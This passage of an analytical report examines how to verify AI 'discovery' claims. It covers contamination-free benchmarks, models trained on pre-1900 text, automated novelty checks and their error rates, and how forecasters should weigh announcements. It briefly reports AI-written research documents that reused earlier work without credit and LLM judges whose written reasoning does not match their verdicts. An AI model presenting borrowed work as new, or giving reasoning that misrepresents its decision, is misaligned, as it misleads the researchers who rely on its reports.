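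Kirgis and colleagues (2026) took an approach closer to First Proof's, using unpublished questions in AI research. Agents did all the engineering on two such questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents the two cases as a check on benchmarks that include only tasks where success is easy to verify.

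An older test in chemistry also relied on dates. For *MOOSE-Chem* (2024), three doctoral students split 51 papers from *Nature*, *Science* and similar journals into a research background, the outside ideas that inspired the work, and the resulting hypothesis. All the papers appeared after the tested model's training data ended. Starting from the background, the system searched for inspirations, combined them, and recovered the main innovation of many of the papers. But the people who wrote each background knew the answer, so the background may have hinted at it. Preprints and conference abstracts can also make an idea public well before the paper appears.

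### Models trained on old text

A more radical design uses a model trained only on text written before a certain date. If the cutoff were 1900, for example, the model could not have read about special relativity, which Albert Einstein published in 1905. If it then worked out the theory from the experiments known at the time, memory could not explain the result.

Michael Hla trained a model, GPT-1900, only on pre-1900 text and asked it to work out modern physics. It has 3.3 billion parameters and learned from about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* It did not arrive at quantum mechanics. This is weak evidence about whether a language model could, because Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 700 times as much text.

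Talkie-1930 is larger, with 13 billion parameters. Alec Radford, David Duvenaud and Nick Levine trained it on English text published before 1931. Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein's Relativity?* describes how they measured how improbable the model rated later events, tested it on programming, and compared it with a twin trained on modern text to measure the effect of the missing text. Programming is a good test because none of today's programming languages existed in 1930, so the model has to learn one from examples. The model is poorly suited to the headline's question, though, because Einstein had published both theories of relativity by 1915, and text from before 1931 discusses them at length. A 1913 cutoff would work for general relativity, and one such model, TypewriterLM, now exists.

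*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports how well several of these models predict text from before and after their cutoffs. It measures this in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model would need to encode each byte of text, so a lower figure means better prediction.

| Model | Cutoff | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 (base) | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 41% |
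| TypewriterLM (base) | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 30% |
| GPT-1900 (base) | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 40% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 19% |

Every model predicts later text less well, as expected, but this does not rule out leaks. A modern footnote in a scanned book, or a reprint filed under its original date, could reveal one crucial idea without noticeably changing an average over millions of words. Anyone claiming that such a model had rediscovered relativity would need to search its training text for that idea. The search is possible because the text is small by modern standards and the people who compiled it know what went into it.

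The other difficulty is that these models have learned little about their own period. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. Talkie-1930 was the best at identifying authentic wording, but on knowledge questions its two versions scored 20 and 23, compared with 98 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. A physicist in 1900 knew a great deal about the puzzling experiments of the day. If the model lacks this knowledge, the tester has to describe the experiments in the prompt, and choosing which ones to describe gives away part of the discovery.

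### What each design controls

| Design | What the model cannot have seen | What can still help it | How long the test lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof | the problem's solution | published proofs of similar results | until the organizers publish the solutions, days after the run |
| Co-scientist | the team's unpublished experiments | the team's earlier papers, and the choice of question | until the team publishes |
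| Epoch AI | the method, and anything after the training cutoff | older methods of the same kind | until the next models, under nine months |
| MOOSE-Chem | the 51 papers | summaries written by people who know the answers | until the next models |
| Historical cutoff | all later human knowledge | leaks in the corpus, and hints in the prompt | indefinitely, if the text is clean |

The tests that can be reused the most are the hardest to apply to strong models. Testers can use an unpublished proof to test the best current system, but only once. They can test a model trained only on text written before 1900 on the same question any number of times, but there is too little old text to train a model as capable as today's. If the strongest systems keep improving by training on ever more recent data, testers will need a steady supply of new unpublished results.

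Storing a copy of a model before the answers are published would keep the problems usable as a test afterward. Anyone could run the stored copy offline with new prompts or a new harness, and any difference in scores would come from the method, since the model's knowledge would be the same. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* does something similar, applying its own harness offline to the October problems after First Proof had published the solutions. It had to use another language model to compare the results with the published answers, which is a weaker check than having two or three referees read each proof.

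## Automated searches for prior work

Specialists cannot read everything that AI systems now produce, so people have begun using programs to judge novelty, as Xie did for some of OpenAI's October manuscripts. Many of these programs are parts of "AI scientist" systems, which propose research ideas, run experiments and write papers. The novelty check determines which ideas get computing time and human attention.

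### From a search to a verdict

A typical check has four steps:

1. A language model turns the idea into search queries.
2. A search engine returns a few related papers, usually only their titles and abstracts. It ranks them by the words they share with the query, or by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. A language model compares the idea with these papers.
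4. A rule turns the comparison into a verdict, and the system discards or rewrites ideas that fail.

Small differences in the rule for deciding whether an idea is new can change the result. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, an October 2026 audit from the University of Illinois, describes the rules of several systems. AI Scientist v1 rejects an idea if its model has not reached a decision after ten rounds of searching, whereas CoI-Agent accepts an idea if its search finds nothing. A check by Chenglei Si and colleagues compares the idea with five papers one at a time and rejects it if the model finds the same problem and approach in any of them. If the model wrongly reported a match in 20% of comparisons, and these errors were independent, this check would reject about two thirds of new ideas (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

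The retrieved papers can also lead the model to reject a novel idea or accept an unoriginal one. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested six language models on AI-generated ideas and on ideas from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They examined ten cases in which showing a model five related abstracts turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one case, reviewers had praised an idea that combined two concepts, and the model agreed. After it saw papers that each presented one of the concepts, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". In another, the model correctly called an idea "a broad composition of known components", then changed its verdict to novel after the search, seemingly because it treated the five abstracts as all the existing work.

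Verdicts also depend on the wording of the question. Sternlicht and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 which of two ideas conference reviewers had judged novel, and separately asked which idea was novel, without mentioning reviewers. The two questions produced different verdicts for 55.8% of the pairs. Even with unlimited searches, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11 points lower than the older Claude Opus 4.6 did with five abstracts, and it cost ten times as much.

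Without a strict rule, language models tend to rate novelty generously. The models tested in *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) mostly gave middling or fairly high ratings and rarely called an idea "not novel". *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) found that models preferred research questions written by other models to those written by the papers' human authors. Reading a model's explanation is not a reliable safeguard, because *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found that the written reasoning often does not match the final verdict.

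### Uncredited reuse in 50 AI-written documents

Experts can also miss reuse if nobody asks them to look for it. Earlier studies had asked experts to rate the novelty of AI-generated ideas, but Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled 50 research documents written by language models.

The experts judged that 36% of the documents paraphrased earlier work or borrowed heavily from it. Gupta and Pruthi then contacted the researchers who wrote the earlier papers, and 12 documents (24%) remained after this check. The documents did not credit their sources. One proposed a "resonance graph", which was an existing technique under a new name.

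The true share could be higher or lower. Experts can only recognize papers they know or find, but people asked to look for similarities may see too many. Asking the original authors helps only partly, since they may be too quick to see their own ideas in other people's work.

The documents had passed the plagiarism checks built into the systems that produced them. Gupta and Pruthi also had a language model plagiarize ideas on purpose, and found that automated detectors were inadequate at catching the plagiarism. Software that looks for shared wording is poorly suited to this problem because a language model can restate a whole method without repeating a sentence.

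### An audit with 1,060 proposals

Measuring how often a novelty check is wrong requires ideas whose novelty is already known. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* mostly uses publication dates to determine whether an idea is new. Its cutoff is March 2026, after the training data of the models it uses as judges ends. It gives each check a proposal and a fixed list of earlier papers to compare it with.

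| Set | Proposals | How the team made them | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised papers | 400 | A model rewrote 100 papers from after the cutoff as new proposals, in four degrees of disguise | Reject if the original is on the list, accept if it is not |
| Later-published ideas | 400 | A model generated ideas, and the team kept those with a contribution that appeared only in papers from after the cutoff | Accept |
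| Disputed papers | 160 | A model rewrote ICLR submissions in which a reviewer had attributed one contribution to a named earlier paper | Name the earlier paper |
| Partly new ideas | 100 | A model added one known contribution to a later-published idea | Accept, and name the source |

The last two sets reflect the audit's recommendation that checks compare individual claims, so that they can identify a known contribution without rejecting the whole paper.

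The team tested seven existing checks, an imitation of the tool OpenNovelty, and its own program, ClaimNov. The main comparison uses 380 of the disguised papers, because five originals had no usable list of earlier papers.

| Check | Disguised papers rejected (of 380) | Same proposals rejected with the original off the list | Later-published ideas rejected | Partly new ideas kept (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
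| Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% | 0 |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% | 2 |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% | 18 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% | 29 |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% | 76 |
| ARC | 85 | 0 | 0% | 100 |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 |
| OpenNovelty imitation | 379 | 38 | 11.5% | 83 |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% | 91 |

Si and colleagues' check caught every copy, but it also rejected nearly all the same proposals when the original was missing, so its rejections are almost uninformative. ARC compares keywords and caught only the most lightly disguised copies. ScholarEval never rejected anything, partly because of the threshold the audit team chose, since ScholarEval produces only a score. With the best threshold, it caught 359 copies but rejected 29.5% of the later-published ideas.

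ClaimNov first splits a proposal into two or three claims on average, each about a problem, a method, a resource or a result. For each claim, it retrieves similar claims of the same type from earlier papers, and a model rates from 1 to 5 how fully each one covers the new claim. The program converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them, giving each match half the weight of the one before. If the three best matches have ratings of 5, 3 and 1, the coverage is

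(1 × 1 + ½ × 0.5 + ¼ × 0) / (1 + ½ + ¼) ≈ 0.71

The team found no good threshold for turning these scores into verdicts. A stronger model therefore reads all the claims, matches and ratings, and decides whether one earlier paper already does substantially what the proposal describes. It rejected 1.5% of ideas that were later published, compared with 11.8% when it saw only the nearest abstracts. Rejecting every proposal whose central claim seemed known gave a rate of 56.8%.

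One of the disputed papers, which ICLR had selected for a spotlight presentation, combined designing molecules with planning how to make them. A reviewer had traced part of its method to an earlier paper. ClaimNov found the earlier paper, rated the overlap 3 out of 5, and accepted the proposal.

ClaimNov kept 91 partly new ideas, compared with 76 for CoI-Agent, the best of the existing checks that also catch copies. But the OpenNovelty imitation kept 83, and its difference from ClaimNov could easily be chance. ClaimNov was also poor at naming the source of the added contribution. It ranked the correct source first in only 25 of the 100 cases, compared with 74 for a simple keyword search.

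The most worrying result comes from a small manual check, in which annotators read 45 ideas that the audit had labelled as new and judged that a paper on the list had already done what 17 of them proposed. ClaimNov accepted all 17. The annotators also judged nine ideas from another group to be already done, and a slightly simpler version of ClaimNov rejected only one of them. The program is good at catching a disguised copy of a single paper, but it seems to miss most accidental duplicates, which an AI laboratory is more likely to announce by mistake.

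The lists are also much shorter than the literature, and searching the whole literature would be harder. When the team lengthened the lists from 20 papers to about 200, ClaimNov caught 28 of 40 of the most heavily disguised papers, down from 35.

### Testing novelty in Lean

In mathematics, a formal library seems to offer a simpler test. The system in *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) generates conjectures and counts one as novel if Lean's `exact?` command cannot prove it from an existing theorem in Mathlib or in the system's own earlier output. Trivial or well-known facts can pass this test if nobody has added them to the library. *MathlibLemma* (2026) describes a system built to find and add "folklore" lemmas, which are intermediate results missing from Mathlib.

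Porto tried to fix both problems with a program called AViD Journal. It takes a paper, has a language model translate each theorem into Lean, and then works through these steps:

1. Six of Lean's automatic tools try to prove the theorem, with 10 to 30 seconds each. If one succeeds, the program calls the theorem trivial.
2. The program searches Mathlib. If it finds the theorem there, it can compare the two proofs by the lemmas they use.
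3. If Mathlib has no match, the program searches two indexes that together hold about 17 million theorems in ordinary mathematical language. One index covers mainly preprints since 1991 and the other covers journals since 1826. A language model decides whether each candidate is equivalent, more general, more specific or different.

To compare two proofs, the program divides the number of lemmas they share by the number that either uses, and subtracts the result from 1. It counts any distance above 0.5 as a different proof. Two proofs that the square root of 2 is irrational shared 5 of 18 lemmas, a distance of 0.72. But Euclid's and Euler's proofs that there are infinitely many primes both became a call to the same Mathlib theorem. The measure compares Lean versions of proofs, which may hide differences between the ideas. Porto did not use it on real papers.

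On 24 test theorems, the triviality filter gave the expected answer for all 22 that had one. To test the whole program realistically, Porto used five papers that their authors had withdrawn because the results were already known, and five others for comparison. The translation step produced Lean code for seven of the ten, but only four of these translations were faithful. An earlier attempt had defined a "congruent number" by a condition that is always true, and Lean accepted it.

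All four faithful translations came from withdrawn papers, and the program did not find the earlier work for any of them. The earlier results, such as one by Hardy and Littlewood from around 1928, were not in the indexes. Twelve withdrawn papers in Porto's larger collection named the work they duplicated. Porto searched both indexes for these works by name and found none of them, so a better comparison method would not have helped.

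Porto also had to correct two errors that any such program could make. It had rejected a 2012 paper as a duplicate of one from 2018, and it had matched three of the seven translated papers to themselves in the index.

### Prior work that these programs miss

A person can check a match by reading the paper that the program names, but can't check a verdict of "new" this way. Laboratories could make a verdict of "new" more informative by running the same search on results whose earlier sources they already know and reporting how many of those sources the search finds.

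No index contains unpublished work, such as Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts or Tsimerman's abandoned attempt at the unit distance problem, so this kind of test would not show how much unpublished work a program misses.

Automated searches can miss earlier work that is in their index if it uses different terminology. Embeddings can match paraphrases, but they work less well when two fields describe the same object in different ways. The search may then never pass the right paper to the model that makes the comparison. The Illinois audit covers only English-language research on AI, so it does not show how well the checks would handle a Soviet chemistry paper or a theorem from a neighbouring branch of mathematics.

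A more general theorem can also imply a result without resembling it. Suppose an AI system proves that all groups with 35 elements have the same structure. A standard textbook theorem covers groups whose size is the product of two primes, provided that the smaller prime does not divide the larger one minus 1. Since 35 is 5 × 7 and 5 does not divide 6, the theorem implies the AI's result, but the textbook might not mention 35. Porto's program sends a theorem to a human reviewer if it finds a more general version, but it must first find that version. Acuaviva and Acuaviva's agents found such implied answers in Banach space theory after restating the questions. Recognizing that a known theorem implies a result is closer to proving a theorem than to searching for one, so automated checks may improve at this as models get better at mathematics.

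## Using discovery claims in forecasts of AI capability

Forecasters can't wait for a full audit of every claim. The A-Lab team corrected its paper more than two years after publishing it, while OpenAI went from one disproved conjecture to 722 manuscripts in five months. Forecasters have to decide how much weight to give an announcement while specialists are still looking for earlier sources for the result, usually without knowing how many other problems the laboratory tried.

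### Ten successes out of ten, or out of five hundred

In a hypothetical example, two laboratories, Alder and Birch, each announce that an AI system has solved ten open problems. Alder gave its system ten problems, and Birch gave its system 500 of similar difficulty. The announcements look the same, and formal proofs could show that all twenty solutions are correct.

The attempt counts matter as soon as someone asks what the systems will do next. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for small samples, adds one success and one failure to the record before calculating a rate:

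Alder: (10 + 1) / (10 + 2) ≈ 92%

Birch: (10 + 1) / (500 + 2) ≈ 2.2%

On 50 more problems of the same kind, a forecaster should expect about 46 solutions from Alder's system and one from Birch's. If each attempt cost $200, Alder paid $200 per solution and Birch paid $10,000.

Birch's system may still be valuable, depending on why it usually fails. If every run has a 2% chance of success on any problem, 100 runs on one problem will solve it about 87% of the time, and a computer can pick out the proof that works. If the system succeeded only because the list contained ten easy problems, more runs won't help. A useful attempt count therefore gives the number of problems and the number of runs on each.

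A low success rate is a bigger problem in fields where nobody can check answers reliably. If reviewers accepted 5% of bad answers, Birch's 490 failures would produce about 25 false discoveries alongside the ten real ones, and only 29% of the accepted results would be right. This is a reason for caution when forecasters extend a record in mathematics to, say, biology.

Laboratories have disclosed little about their attempts. OpenAI did not say how many attempts its August 2026 results took, and even their cost is unclear. It reported roughly $2,000 of tokens, which seems to be the total for all ten results, but Willison read it as the cost of each one.

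In a passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI says that in its September effort its agents produced about 300 billion output tokens on the open Millennium problems and a few others, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, so the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million. The $15 million figure is the better guide to what a laboratory must spend to get such a result, because OpenAI did not know in advance which problem its agents would solve.

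Failed runs are also easy to leave out when they come just before a success. Axios' *AI is changing math* reports that an unreleased version of Claude improved a result related to the Riemann hypothesis in a day and a half, using about 60 subagents and 31 million output tokens. After an initial run failed, Anthropic employees had told the model to "believe in yourself".

### How far to update

Attempt counts help estimate how often a system succeeds. Whether it can invent methods is a separate question, and Bayes' rule shows how much a discovery claim should change the probability that it can. The numbers in this example are also made up.

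A forecaster thinks the odds that an AI system can invent new methods are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The laboratory then announces that the system has invented one. The forecaster judges this announcement twice as likely if the system has the ability than if it does not, so the odds rise to 2 to 4, or 33%. If specialists then audit the claim and it survives, the announcement and the audit together might be ten times as likely if the system has the ability. Multiplying the original odds by ten gives 10 to 4, or 71%.

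These ratios come from estimates of how often each outcome would happen:

| Outcome | If the system can invent methods | If it cannot | Ratio | Probability that it can, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory announces a new method | 60% | 30% | 2 | 33% |
| It announces one, and the claim survives an audit | 50% | 5% | 10 | 71% |
| It announces one, and the claim fails the audit | 10% | 25% | 0.4 | 9% |

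The unaudited claim has a low ratio because a system that only retrieves or recombines known methods will also lead to announcements. The last row shows that a failed audit should leave the forecaster more doubtful than before the announcement. An announced claim has a 39% chance of surviving an audit, and 33% is the average of 71% and 9% weighted by that chance. So 33% is the right figure to use until the audit is done, and staying at 20% would be a mistake.

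Forecasters can go badly wrong by adding up unaudited claims. If ten announcements each doubled the odds of a forecast, they would raise its probability from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to more than 99% (256 to 1). But ten announcements from one laboratory are far from independent. If the first overstated a strategy's novelty because nobody searched the older literature, the others probably did as well, and all ten may provide little more evidence than one. Ten audits by different specialists are closer to independent.

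How strongly a discovery claim counts as evidence depends partly on what the forecaster wants to know. The nine mathematicians who audited the unit distance proof found mostly known ideas in a new setting, so the proof is only modest evidence that the model can invent methods. But it is strong evidence that the model can settle a question that experts had failed to answer. Forecasters should therefore write down their question before they look at the claim.

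### The evidence a claim needs

Eight kinds of evidence would bring a claim close to the audited case. Each one protects the forecaster from a particular error.

| Evidence | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Dated statement of the claim | Letting the claim change to fit whatever the check finds, as when A-Lab's "novel" came to mean new to its prediction platform |
| Statement check | Crediting the system with a harder theorem than the one it proved |
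| Search by specialists in the right field | Mistaking a rediscovery or a transfer for a new method |
| Provenance record | Mistaking contamination for ability |
| Attempt count | Mistaking a rare success for a reliable one |
| Control run | Crediting the new system with what an older model or more computing would have achieved |
| Estimate of human effort spent | Mistaking a neglected problem for a hard one |
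| Later re-audit | Keeping a forecast that depends on a claim that has since failed |

A dated statement takes almost no effort to produce. Before starting, a laboratory could publish an encrypted list of the problems it will try, as First Proof did with its answers, and release the key afterwards. The list would also provide most of the attempt count. Statement checks usually take little work because a few specialists can read the definitions without reading the proof, although the Yang–Mills committee had to write new tests.

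Laboratories should also be able to report the number of attempts easily, since they have records of what they ran. They rarely do, probably because the number would make their results look less impressive and show competitors where their models fail.

A control run costs about as much as the original effort, which is trivial for results that took a few thousand dollars but expensive for Navier–Stokes. It also needs enough problems to distinguish improvement from chance. Suppose a new system solves 12 of 100 problems and last year's model solves nine with the same budget. Chance alone would often produce a difference of three. If the older model solved only one, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The older model must have no access to the published solutions, so the laboratory should run the control before the announcement. This test may be the most useful item on the list for forecasters,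 because forecasts depend on how quickly systems are improving, and a single result doesn't show that.

Specialists can estimate human effort by recording who worked on a problem, for how long and with what approach. The approach matters because, for example, few people had tried to disprove the unit distance conjecture. Gowers's measure of difficulty would add an estimate of how many hints an expert needs. Specialists should make these estimates before they see the solution, as the contributors to First Proof's second batch did.

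Re-auditing a claim takes little work, but it is nobody's job. Until someone re-audits a new batch of claims about Erdős problems, a forecaster could assume that about 30% of them will turn out not to be novel, as happened with those in Tao's wiki. Other fields may have very different rates.

Laboratories resist the provenance record most, but a recent audit suggests what they may be willing to accept. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. But METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could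 not discuss. An examiner of discovery claims could work on the same terms, with access to the training data and logs. Readers would still have to trust the examiner, but they would know which conclusions depended on undisclosed evidence.

OpenAI's August release met only part of this standard. Willison called its Lean proofs and reconstructed reasoning "a decent level of transparency", but he also wanted the prompts. The announcement included no control run.

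### What forecasting questions count as a discovery

Forecasting platforms mostly avoid judging novelty. They ask about problems so famous that people would almost certainly have noticed a published solution. The platforms differ mainly in how much human help they allow and who has to accept the proof.

The forecasting site Metaculus has one of the strictest questions about AI discovery. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) concerns a Millennium problem and requires publication in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. In June 2026 the median of its 17 forecasters was December 2035, with about a 26% chance of a date before 2030. A market on the prediction site Manifold, *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, requires a "formally accepted proof". In July 2025 its prices implied a 31% chance of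 one by the end of 2029.

The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) used much looser wording. It asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions) and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. The median expert gave 60% for 2040 (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

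On a plain reading, two proofs from late 2026 meet LEAP's condition but may not meet Metaculus's. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof meets LEAP's condition even if much of the approach came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. It can't meet Metaculus's until a journal publishes it, and someone would have to decide whether agents whose work people redirected were "operating independently". Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude probably fails Metaculus's condition because a mathematician was working with the model. A forecaster who quotes "December 2035" or "60% by 2040" without the question's wording could misdate the same event by a decade.

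Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets and Metaculus cover only a small sample of questions and play games with resolution criteria. He thinks AI forecasters, which now match or beat top humans on traditional questions, largely solve the problem. They can answer any question at little cost, but researchers still need to learn how well they do on less conventional ones. Whether a method is new is one such question, and an AI forecaster's answer to it is hard to score when specialists disagree.

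None of the three wordings distinguishes invention from recombination. A question that did would need its own audit. For example, it could ask whether at least two of three specialists chosen in advance will say, one year after publication, that they know of no precedent for a proof's main method. Paying the specialists would make it more expensive than an ordinary question, but forecasters would know who decides and when.

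### A forecast that relies on research speed

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario about rapid progress towards superhuman AI, doesn't appear to use discovery claims as a direct input to its forecasting models. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts the automation of coding from three measures: the length of coding task that AI models can complete, how much they speed up software engineers, and AI company revenue.

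Some forecasters revised their forecasts sharply in November because of METR's report on Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the method. Over 11 weeks, METR reviewed internal performance data, computing use, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

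From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model gave less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. Barring a deliberate slowdown, they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, previously gave even odds that this would happen before 2029.

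Most of the simpler forecasting methods extrapolate a trend, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated or the speed-up its employees report. One method estimates "research taste", the skill of judging which experiments are worth running, but infers it from the pace of progress.

Unlike a list of discoveries, measured speed reflects a laboratory's failures as well as its successes, but estimates of it vary widely. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The AI Futures figure is close to 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74. Raising 1.4 to the same power gives about 1.3, and the full range of estimates gives 1.1 to 2.3. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, and outsiders cannot see most of what METR relied on.

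Discovery claims could become more useful to forecasters as other measures become less informative. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI research skills are getting harder to measure. A benchmark stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it. Open problems don't have this limit, but forecasters can't use results on them to estimate a trend without attempt counts and control runs.

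### Most forecasters expected too little

A forecaster who took every doubt about novelty seriously could still have badly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The public and superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, recalls that forecasters he helped commission in 2021 expected much slower progress than occurred on MATH, a set of mathematical test problems.

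Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* assesses forecasters more favourably on the questions in one survey, which 421 people answered around the start of 2025. The table combines its results with Todd's.

| Subject | Forecasters | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems with known answers), end of 2025 | Survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | Survey | 88% | 80.9% |
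| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | Survey | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
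| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem | AI researchers, December 2024 | about 2054 | September 2026 |

The survey's respondents were unusually optimistic, and most of those with AI experience were early in their careers. They were nearly right about FrontierMath a year ahead. Todd was more optimistic than most of his fellow panelists, yet in August 2025 he forecast a lower score for the end of 2026 than the survey's respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. The information needed for a better forecast was therefore available.

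Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. Their forecast was still much closer than one with a median of 2054 for an event that happened in 2026.

Todd's worst miss was giving a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. He says this was partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having "genuinely novel insights". He may be right that the two abilities differ, but a system with only the first can still solve such a problem. In effect, he forecast whether AI would find a new method, when the question was only whether it would find a solution.

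### When recombination is enough

If recombining known methods can solve famous problems, a lack of new methods is no reason for forecasters to lower their predictions of how many problems AI will solve next year. Similarly, METR's estimate of research speed could be right even if Claude has never invented a training method, because a laboratory can speed up its research by running ordinary experiments faster.

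Novelty matters more over longer periods. In a last invented example, known methods can solve 300 of the problems on a list, and each year AI systems solve half of those 300 that are still unsolved. They solve 150 in the first year, 75 in the second and about 38 in the third, or about 263 in all. A forecaster who extended the first year's pace would expect 450. But if each solution makes one more problem solvable, the supply stays at 300 and the systems keep solving 150 a year.

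Some evidence supports the second possibility. OpenAI listed five papers that built on the unit distance disproof within three months, including one by Bloom, Sawin and two co-authors showing that the sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers. The conjecture is, roughly, that a large set of numbers must have nearly as many distinct sums or products as possible. So a proof that mostly combined known ideas gave mathematicians a new tool. However, people wrote the five papers, and nobody has measured how often AI solutions lead to progress on other problems, or whether AI systems could make such connections without people.

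The discount should be largest for questions that known methods cannot answer. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the clearest case, because complexity theorists have proved that some standard kinds of argument can't settle it. A record of recombining known methods is weak evidence of when AI will solve it. If AI did solve it, the proof would be much stronger evidence of invention than the unit distance result, even before anyone had searched for precedents.
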